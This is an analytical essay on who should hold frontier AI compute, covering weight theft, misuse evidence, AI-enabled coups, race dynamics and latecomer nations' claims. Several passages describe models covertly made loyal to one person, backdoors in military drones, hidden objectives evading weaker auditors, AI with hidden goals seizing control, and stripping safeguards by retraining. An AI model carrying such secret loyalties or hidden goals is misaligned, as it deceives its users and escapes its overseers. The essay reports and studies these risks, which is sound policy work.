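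Governments have strong reasons to steal AI technology. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China may want to steal model weights, training methods or chips, both to strengthen its own industry and to weaken American markets and influence. Today's leading developers would struggle to stop a powerful state. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that developers were not on track to reach SL5, the security level meant to withstand the most capable states. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a year-long investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that even the most advanced American data centres under construction were probably vulnerable and that some might be impossible to upgrade later.

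A powerful state that can already steal from the leading companies would gain little from a badly protected newcomer. The newcomer would be a more useful target for criminal groups and smaller states that cannot break into those companies. A country whose models were two years behind the frontier would also have less worth stealing than one that hosted a leading developer's weights in a local data centre.

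That second arrangement is becoming a practical issue. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that spies or insiders could steal weights or sabotage equipment, and that a host government could use its own laws to make a company disclose data or change its operations. It adds that the host would gain leverage in later disputes, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive. An article in Lawfare on shared data centres notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over these sites and fewer ways to impose security standards.

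Foreign sites may also be easier to attack physically. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. Such an attack gives no one a new capability, but it could set back a country that had put its whole share of frontier compute in one place.

Brookings does not conclude that these risks rule out hosting abroad. Much depends on what a data centre does, since training a frontier model exposes more valuable secrets than running a widely available one for local users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep developing data centres with the Gulf states under security conditions. It also recommended helping other countries get useful AI applications, which would give them less reason to want their own frontier compute.

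### Users and people who can change a model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the company can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. For example, researchers have found experimental malware that, while running, contacts an AI service to generate code that evades antivirus software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of evidence up to late 2025, such malware is easy to disrupt because the service can suspend the attacker's account.

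People who hold the weights can run the model offline, where nobody can watch them or cut them off. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Someone who controls training could also give the model a hidden objective, so that it served a small group while appearing to serve its users. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established how feasible such tampering would be in practice.

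Giving a latecomer nation access to hosted models, rather than frontier compute, would probably add little to global misuse because so many people already have access. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users in 2025. New developers are a larger change because they can train and modify models, and the danger they add depends heavily on how well their governments supervise them.

Governments differ widely in how they regulate AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, contrast the European Union, which tends to regulate as a precaution, with the United States, which prefers to wait for known harms or market failures. They see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by weakening safety rules, because accidents mostly harm the country that adopts AI carelessly. But their argument covers accidents and excludes cyberattacks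 on other countries. A country whose lax rules let criminals attack foreigners suffers little of the harm. The harm from a loss of control over AI or an engineered epidemic could also spread far beyond the country where it began.

Strict rules in most countries cannot prevent such harm if attackers can use a model from somewhere else. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. The companies added these safeguards under their own policies, and a developer elsewhere could make a similar model without them. One survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

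According to an article in Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks could come from systems that companies use internally before releasing them. A government that licenses new models may therefore still miss these risks. To oversee such systems, a regulator would need access to the laboratory, and a treaty would depend on every government with a frontier developer providing that access.

### How much models help attackers

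The evidence of misuse is strongest for fraud and cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an overview from November, reports many incidents and rapid growth. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions.

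These cases show that AI helps attackers, but not how many additional attacks it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that better detection may also have increased the number of recorded attacks. It reports no known real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. Models have become much more capable since that evidence was gathered, so it is a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

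Most of the evidence on biological misuse comes from experiments on harmless or theoretical tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of written and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI users also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

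Laboratory work produced a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks and without human guidance, the participants attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

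With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers therefore pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

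Both experiments used models from around mid-2025. Together they suggest that AI had made expert knowledge easy to obtain, but that much of the practical work was still difficult. In Anthropic's trials for Claude Opus 4, a model without safeguards gave substantial help with planning tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. However, Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies of this kind for having as few as eight to ten participants. Newer models may help more with practical work, and experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in 2026 that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

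The experiments also cast doubt on how much safety hosted access provides. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety filters switched off, which is roughly what someone who could modify a model would have. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but 89.6 percent of participants still reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. At least in 2025, developers' control over their users protected less against biological misuse than it could have.

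### The case for resilience

Critics of restriction accept that people will misuse AI but doubt that limiting who has it will prevent this for long. They favour resilience, which means making society better able to block attacks and recover from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model are limited because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. The model also may not have access to the other steps of the plan, which can look equally innocent. They conclude that the main defences belong where the harm would occur. Email filters and secure browsers can stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and controls on dangerous materials can stop a biological attack whether the attacker learned from AI or a textbook.

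They also argue that wide access strengthens these defences. A company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them, and it usually has better access to that software than the attacker does. If governments restrict capable models, determined adversaries may train their own while many defenders go without. Relying on a few models also creates a weakness, because one flaw in a model could expose every product that depends on it.

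Nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more holders, would also become harder to enforce every year. Helen Toner explained in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster now may run on a powerful home computer a couple of years later. To keep it from terrorists indefinitely, governments would have to monitor ever smaller machines and ever more people.

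Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking. She supports modest delays in releasing models to lengthen the buffer, but not attempts to make it permanent.

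In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They point out that security researchers have long had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders adopted the same tools, and software became safer. They argue that if restriction can delay public access by only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into preparing for what follows.

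### Which threats each argument fits

The case for resilience is strongest for ordinary cybercrime. Developers of widely used software can distribute a fix to millions of users, and AI can help them find the flaw. But many organisations are slow to install fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, also need reliable tools, and there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools. A few months' warning could therefore help a hospital a lot if someone uses the time to secure its systems.

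Defenders have less room for error in biology than in cybersecurity, because a government cannot protect people from a new pathogen as quickly as a company can repair its software, and a single successful attack could kill millions. Hong and colleagues' results support the view that practical barriers still mattered in 2025, and screening DNA orders would strengthen those barriers against every attacker, whether or not they use AI. Restricting the most dangerous models and tools seems worthwhile here even if it only delays their spread, particularly while DNA screening and disease monitoring remain incomplete.

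Neither Toner nor Narayanan and Kapoor offer much reassurance about loss of control. Toner says her argument does not cover it, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative and would mainly use the same downstream defences against it, but concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence. If the danger comes from training or running the most advanced systems, limiting the number of developers addresses it more directly than preparing society for the systems' release.

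Toner's distinction also explains why her criticism of nonproliferation does not apply to a cap on frontier compute. Governments cannot track every computer that could run last year's model, but they can restrict clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she criticized a reported plan to supply that many chips to the UAE, an autocracy, and rejected the claim that China would otherwise provide them. A treaty on frontier compute could therefore influence who develops new capabilities first, while doing little to stop criminals from obtaining older ones.

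The number of frontier developers matters for resilience too, because the adaptation buffer shrinks sharply once any one of them publishes a dangerous model or has one stolen. If each developer keeps a new capability private for two years on average, and releases and thefts occur independently at a constant rate, the first release or theft would come after an average of eight months with three developers and 2.4 months with ten. A country several years behind the frontier would not yet have the capability, so it would not shorten this time. If it used its share of compute to catch up, it would, unless it kept its models private longer and protected them better than the existing developers do.

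## The case that concentration is the greater danger

People who consider concentration the greater danger expect some catastrophic risks to rise as the number of frontier developers falls. Every developer is a possible source of accidents, leaks and thefts, but it can also restrain the others. If only one company or state can build the most capable systems, nobody else can match its power or easily find its mistakes, and excluded governments have reason to fear it.

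### Seizing power without supporters

A coup today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and workers have to stay at their jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI systems that obey one person could replace all of these people.

This could happen openly. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. If the designers never settled whether the law overrides those orders, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. It could also happen in secret. A chief executive might tell a company's AI engineers to make the next generation of models covertly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army might eventually buy drones that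 run on one of them. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses any human at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

The number of developers matters most in this last case, because rivals with similar systems could defend themselves and other people. It also matters for secret loyalties, which an auditor with much weaker AI than the developer might miss. If there were only one advanced project, the only organisation able to check the army's software could be the one that supplied it. The number matters less for open loyalty, since a president can demand obedient robots whether there is one supplier or five. Forethought therefore expects the risk to be much higher with a single project, but still serious with several.

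The evidence for this mechanism is partly historical. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, largely because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep other forces from intervening. Researchers have also produced some experimental evidence by training models to pursue hidden objectives, although in 2025 the models' deception was basic and easy to discover. The remaining support comes from hypothetical scenarios. In one of Forethought's, the US government merges all frontier development under a single director, who replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and has them put a backdoor into the military's drones. The scenario shows how each step could lead to the next, but not how likely any of them is.

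A coup of this kind could also end in loss of control. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to supervise it. If the AI had hidden goals, the plotters would have made it easier for the AI to take control.

Power could also concentrate slowly and legally. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that governments now depend on their citizens' work and taxes, and so have a selfish reason to keep them healthy and content. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. In a podcast episode that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Hadshar doubted that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries at human speed, would still work at the speed of AI.

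A small lead may be enough to start this process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) observes that when growth itself speeds up, a leader pulls further ahead even if everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose two economies are one year apart on a curve where output doubles in eight years, then in four, two and one. The leader is about 6 percent richer at the start, 50 percent richer after 14 years and twice as rich after 15. Under ordinary exponential growth, the percentage gap would stay the same.

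Nobody knows whether AI will produce growth like that, and power is still far from fully concentrated. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1 percent. Someone who captured one government would still face all the others, unless that government was already far ahead of them.

### Errors that only a rival would find

A developer alone at the frontier has no peer to check its work. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each outside group with comparable expertise has a 30 percent chance of finding it. If the groups search independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 51 percent with two groups and 83 percent with five.

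Those percentages are invented, and the evidence for the mechanism is mostly argument. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Hadshar wrote with colleagues, says competitors have the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice, and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. It offers no data on how often either happens.

Rivals can test released models, but not those that a company uses only internally. They may also miss the same flaws as the developer if everyone trains models in the same way. Exposing a flaw helps only if the flaw takes time to do damage. Competition is therefore a better defence against a secret loyalty, which might lie dormant for years, than against a system that escapes during its first tests.

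A single project could try to appoint its own critics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and a plan for responding to a power grab from within. But the auditors and the team would work for the project and may lose their jobs for finding a fault in its model, while a rival company would gain from finding one.

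### Why excluded states might attack

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that whoever first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could use it to stop every other AI programme by force. A government that expected this would have a reason to act first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, if progress were fast enough, the first successful project could become a de facto world government. That prospect would give excluded states a reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

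Even friendly states might resist. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes threats that American allies could make if the United States developed AGI alone. They could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, ban their citizens from joining American projects, or offer their products to China instead. Some countries could threaten cyberattacks or war. According to the note, such threats seem unlikely today, but governments would probably behave differently if they believed they were about to lose all influence.

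Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect this fear to the theory that shifts in power between states are a cause of war. Scholars have held this view since Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta. AI could make such shifts harder to judge, because a government can't count its rival's AI capabilities the way it counts missiles, and both sides might go to war expecting to win.

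Experts disagree about whether AI could ever make a first strike decisive. Some fear it could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might be quick to shoot in a crisis even if this fear were unfounded. History supports the general claim that states fear being overtaken, but the idea that one would start a war to stop an AI project is still hypothetical.

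This mechanism depends on who the developers are as well as how many there are. To officials in Beijing, three American laboratories may be almost as threatening as one, so a fourth would not reassure them. A Chinese laboratory would, but it would also make the race closer. The alternative is to promise excluded states a share of the benefits and respect for their sovereignty, but they would need to believe that the leader would keep its promises once nobody could force it to.

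### A larger prize and a harder race

The evidence for the remaining mechanism comes from formal modelling. The table shows how the race between three labs in Gan's model changes with the size of the commercial prize, as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. A month's head start improves a lab's odds by the same amount in every case, and a higher hurdle again makes the race faster.

| Prize as a share of the labs' total value | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
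|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 12.0 | 95% | 81% |

A plan to allow only one developer to remain would probably raise the stakes of the race, since the winner would gain a monopoly and the losers would have to close. The stakes could be even higher between states, though Gan models only companies. Such a plan could therefore make the race more dangerous as soon as developers began to expect it.

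But this is an argument against racing to become the monopolist. It doesn't apply once a monopoly exists, because a single lab in Gan's model has nobody to race and carries a risk of only about 6 percent. If governments merged the existing developers into a single project on agreed terms, there might be no race.

### The debate over a single Western project

In a 2024 Forethought paper, Hadshar and colleagues ask whether governments should try to merge the Western AGI developers and examine three likely effects of doing so.

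Merging the Western AI companies would end the race between them, although regulation might moderate that race anyway. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled compute could extend the American lead and allow a pause at the most dangerous moment, but bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own developers faster.

A single project could also be either more or less secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better government protection, but it would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and colleagues think theft by terrorists and smaller states would probably become rarer. They are less sure about China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

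The effect on power is clearer. The project would have no Western competitor, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the US government. Rules could soften these effects, for instance by requiring the project to license its models to many companies. But a monopoly can drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive. Mainly for this reason, the paper's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it warns against confidence in either direction.

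That judgement depends on how dangerous misaligned AI is, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hadshar and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from it below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger if it made a long pause more likely. Hadshar and colleagues also say they would change their minds if the government could not secure several projects at once, or if China had too little compute to respond.

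A single project may not be inevitable, though some people favour planning for one because they think it is. Training costs are rising, but Forethought points out that a second developer can survive as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of training. Governments could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

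In a later report on coups, published in April 2025, Forethought advised governments to avoid centralisation unless they needed it to reduce other risks. In a January 2026 note on an international project, however, it tentatively favoured a coalition of democracies over an American project, regulated companies or a project run by the United Nations. Forethought reasoned that if a single project might come to govern the world, several governments should control it, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

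The note's author has since become more hesitant, and now expects a smaller burst of progress from AI improving its own software and thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that its researchers do not plan to continue. A smaller burst of progress would weaken both sides of the debate, because a monopoly would be less necessary and less dangerous. Another Forethought article, published in October 2026 by Avi Parrack, weakens the case for pooling compute. According to Forethought's newsletter, it argues that the United States can slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

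### If every lab published its findings

In Gan's model, several developers can coexist without a race if every lab immediately publishes what it learns about making models more capable. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, which advances with the average share of compute they devote to capability research.

Now let one of N labs raise its own share by a small amount dx. The average rises by dx/N, with two effects:

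- Every lab reaches the end of the takeoff period sooner, by τdx/N months, where τ is the number of months saved per unit of extra research. The lab has gained no ground on its rivals, so its chance of winning the prize is still 1/N.
- The industry's total hazard rises by H′dx/N, where H′ is the hazard added per unit of extra research.

The lab now weighs the extra hazard against the value of earlier profits, which is the monthly discount rate r times the months saved. Both sides contain dx/N, which cancels, so the lab stops speeding up when H′/τ = r. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would stop at the same point. If findings stay private, the lab moves its own arrival forward by the full τdx months but still counts only H′dx/N of the hazard. Even with no prize to win, it then keeps speeding up until H′/τ = Nr.

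With three labs, removing only the prize cuts capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.33 percent. Immediate publication cuts it to 0.06 percent, nearly halting it, just as the common rule does.

Real publication falls short of this ideal in three ways. Labs publish late, so the lab that makes a discovery has a head start until it publishes. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that work. And foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. Gan leaves this out of the model, but it could be the most serious problem, because a foreign developer could use everyone else's findings and publish none of its own. Sharing findings only with domestic labs would not help unless those labs could keep them from foreign spies.

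Under a compute treaty, labs in every member state would have to share their findings. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they would struggle to notice that a member had kept a better algorithm to itself. Gan's hazard also covers only accidents and loss of control. Published findings could help criminals or hostile governments build dangerous models, so a policy that slowed the race might still increase misuse.

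### Does a second state check the first?

Giving compute to other states may protect them from a state that dominates AI, but it does much less to protect people from their own governments. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. A treaty that allocated compute permits equally per person would therefore give nearly three quarters of them to those countries' governments.

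AI can help such governments control their citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, though it worsens authoritarian practices rather than creating them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that democratic governments have also increased spending on AI surveillance.

Governments already run surveillance and censorship systems without a share of frontier compute, so withholding it would protect few people from them. Frontier compute would matter more to a ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI, because that would require the most capable models and enough chips to run vast numbers of copies. A ruler who no longer needed human supporters could be almost impossible to remove.

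Spreading frontier compute among states may therefore make global domination less likely but dictatorship within some countries more likely. Suppose five states have frontier AI and each has an independent 2 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup. The chance of at least one coup is about 10 percent, compared with 2 percent if only one state has frontier AI. But a coup leader in one of the five would face four capable rivals, while one in the only frontier state might face none.

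Forethought would limit control to a coalition of democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that moving from one ruler to representing a hundred million people is a far greater gain than moving from there to representing all eight billion. The survey is weak evidence, because it measures opinions rather than how governments would use AI, and 31 percent is not reassuring. The second argument treats representation as a way to add moral diversity, but people outside the coalition might object that they had no say in decisions that could govern their lives.

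### More overseers without more developers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and whether people can contest decisions. Accountability requires people who can inspect a developer, refuse it permission or shut it down. More people can hold these powers without anyone else training a frontier model.

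Forethought sketches one such arrangement, in which a central project does only the initial training and safety testing. It must then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them. There is still one frontier developer, but many organisations can study its work, and none of them has to race it. In the international version, founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights and a switch that could disable the data centres. A comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* adds that membership would remove a country's reason to build its own frontier AI.

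Oversight also creates risks. A government with an off switch could use it to extract concessions, and every complete copy of a model is another target for thieves. Inspectors who test a model on the developer's own machines do not add to the risk of theft, because they do not hold a copy. They can still miss a secret loyalty in the model if they lack powerful AI of their own or cannot see how the developer trained it.

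Overseers also need leverage over developers. The Netherlands and Japan have it because leading chipmakers depend on equipment made there, and they could use that leverage without training a frontier model. Most latecomer nations have nothing comparable to withhold, so seats on an oversight board would give them only as much influence as the treaty granted and the leading states continued to respect.

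## The case that latecomer nations are owed capability of their own

Governments that have nothing to withhold from the leading AI states have a strong reason to want their own AI capability. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in how AI develops. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the essay cites estimates that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 percent and all other countries 18 percent. Per person, the United States gained about 75 times as much as countries other than China. A cap that froze those proportions would give legal force to a lead the United States gained commercially.

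### Five different claims

Speeches about a fair share of AI often combine demands that need different remedies. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, separates the wish for economic growth from the wish for technological self-determination, and notes that sharing money may do little for self-determination. Latecomers' own statements contain five claims.

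The simplest argument is about material gain. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could enlarge sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 percent over a decade, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The World Bank, far more optimistic, speaks of a century's worth of development in ten years, provided that countries close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Those conditions don't include having a frontier developer of their own, and a clinic in Kinshasa gains as much from a foreign model that reads X-rays well as from a Congolese one.

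The clinic also needs to know that it can keep using the model. Zenobia Chan points out in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (The Straits Times, 2026) that a model can be cheap but poor at Khmer or Tamil, and that a public agency may find it too disruptive to switch suppliers once its work depends on one. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, wants access to data, computing resources and models to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory".

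Deliberate exclusion is a different danger from high prices or poor service. *Govt To Double Down on Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its latest model. *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (IANS, 2026) quotes Tejasvi Surya, an Indian member of parliament, complaining that access had ended "overnight, without notice". He concluded that India had no alternative to sovereign AI, meaning systems under its own control. The Indian government began planning domestically controlled infrastructure. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to embrace open-source models.

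Open models may offer quicker protection. If India already holds a model's weights and has the chips to run it, nobody can withdraw the model, though it will gradually fall behind the frontier. An Indian frontier developer would probably still need foreign chips to train its next model, so a share of compute permits would not by itself protect India from another directive.

A claim to a voice in AI governance concerns the rules rather than the technology. A country could help shape the rules without having any advanced chips, and having its own models would not guarantee it a say. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects many similar statements. The UN secretary-general,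 António Guterres, compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

Only the argument from self-determination clearly requires a country to build something itself. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Even this argument leaves open how advanced the models must be. A country might adapt an existing model to its own languages, laws and schools with a small fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

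### The right to development

Much of the support for these claims comes from the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). Article 1 entitles every person and all peoples to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development, and ties this right to self-determination. The first two verbs matter here because a country that only buys finished AI may enjoy development without contributing much to it. Article 3 obliges states to cooperate in eliminating obstacles to development. Article 4 describes international cooperation as essential for providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities".

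The duty to eliminate obstacles applies more directly to a compute treaty than to the market. A country that can't afford a frontier data centre faces an obstacle that perhaps nobody intended. If it raises the money but a treaty forbids construction, other states have created the obstacle and owe the country a justification.

The Declaration gives weaker support to a right to frontier compute specifically. It names no technology, and foreign models might count as appropriate means of development. It also makes the human person the central subject of development, so a national model that did nothing for citizens would not fulfil the right to development.

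It also does not settle what to do when one country's development endangers everyone. The preamble describes peace and security as essential to development, and under Article 7 states should disarm and spend the savings on development, particularly in poorer countries. Article 9 rules out any right to act with the aim of violating human rights, but a developer that carelessly loses control of a model has no such aim.

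According to its drafting history, 146 states voted for the United Nations' *Declaration on the Right to Development*. The United States, which has since received most of the new compute, voted against it. General Assembly declarations are not legally binding.

### The complaint against two tiers

India conducted five nuclear tests in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998). He objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to accept, divided the world into haves and have-nots. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, which Singh thought made the inequality permanent and gave it legitimacy.

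Singh argued that Western governments kept their nuclear weapons because they believed in deterrence, and asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

A compute cap could reproduce the features Singh disliked, including a qualifying date, a closed list of developers and no expiry. If an American government considers frontier AI vital to its own security and prosperity, it could not easily tell India that the technology would do nothing for India's.

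This is a good argument against a double standard, but it doesn't show whether the haves should give up what they have or the have-nots should acquire it. Singh also complained about unequal protection, writing that most of the world sheltered under some power's nuclear umbrella and only Africa and southern Asia were left outside. By analogy, a latecomer with a trustworthy guarantee of AI access would have less to complain about than one with no guarantee, though it would still be in the lower tier.

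### Eight million expected deaths

Even a just claim may have to give way if meeting it endangers everybody. Suppose a latecomer receives a share of compute, becomes a frontier developer and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The figure is invented, and it is far below the 2 percent per developer in the earlier examples. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of additional deaths is

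0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

About 1.5 million of those deaths would be in India, and many others would be in countries that the allocation was supposed to help.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths worldwide | Outside the US and China | In a country of 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 830,000 | 650,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 8.3 million | 6.5 million | 80,000 |
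| 1.9 percentage points | 160 million | 125 million | 1.5 million |

A government that counted only its own citizens would ignore nearly all of this harm. If a country of 80 million could save a million of its people over twenty years by having its own frontier developer, that benefit would outweigh the 80,000 deaths expected at home from the added risk, but not the 8.3 million expected worldwide. Expected deaths worldwide would exceed the lives saved if the project added more than about 0.012 percentage points of risk. Published estimates of the total risk vary too widely for anyone to measure a difference that small.

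The estimate of a million lives saved is probably too high as well. It should be compared with what dependable access to someone else's model would achieve, which might be to save most of the same people.

But the same calculation also counts against incumbents. If three developers each carry an independent 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, removing one lowers the total risk by 1.9 percentage points, or nearly 160 million expected deaths. To justify that risk, the developer would have to do an enormous amount of good that the other two could not do in its place. If its customers could switch to a rival's similar model within a week, they might lose little if it closed. The newcomer might work on languages and diseases that no incumbent finds profitable. Expected harm is therefore a reason to restrict whichever developer adds the most risk for the least benefit, whether or not it arrived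 last.

Incumbents can reply that experience may have made them more careful than a newcomer would be, that others rely on their safety research, and that closing one of them could leave power in fewer hands. But these are arguments about risk and benefit, so a latecomer could answer them with a good enough safety record or a useful enough model.

Under a fixed cap, a newcomer's compute would come out of the incumbents' shares, which could offset some or all of the risk it adds.

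### Who agreed to the risk

An estimate of expected deaths does not account for who agreed to the danger. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", so a handful of companies or governments could not decide how to manage them. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports the speech. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked who benefits from AI, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm.

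Almost everyone accepts that some risks can be imposed without unanimous consent. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians without asking them. People mostly tolerate this because they use the roads themselves, can vote for a government that would lower the speed limit, and can claim compensation if a driver injures them. Someone in Dhaka has no comparable say over an American AI laboratory. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to compensate, so any compensation would have to come beforehand, perhaps as money or access.

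Lack of consent is a much better argument for giving latecomer nations a say in frontier development than for creating another developer. A frontier developer in India would impose risks on people in Bangladesh and Barbados without their consent, just as American developers already do. If the existing risk is unjust because nobody asked them, a new developer would add to the injustice.

It is also unclear whose consent should count. One vote for each state would give Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, as much influence as India. Where citizens cannot remove their government, its consent is weak evidence that they consent.

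### Safety as a pretext

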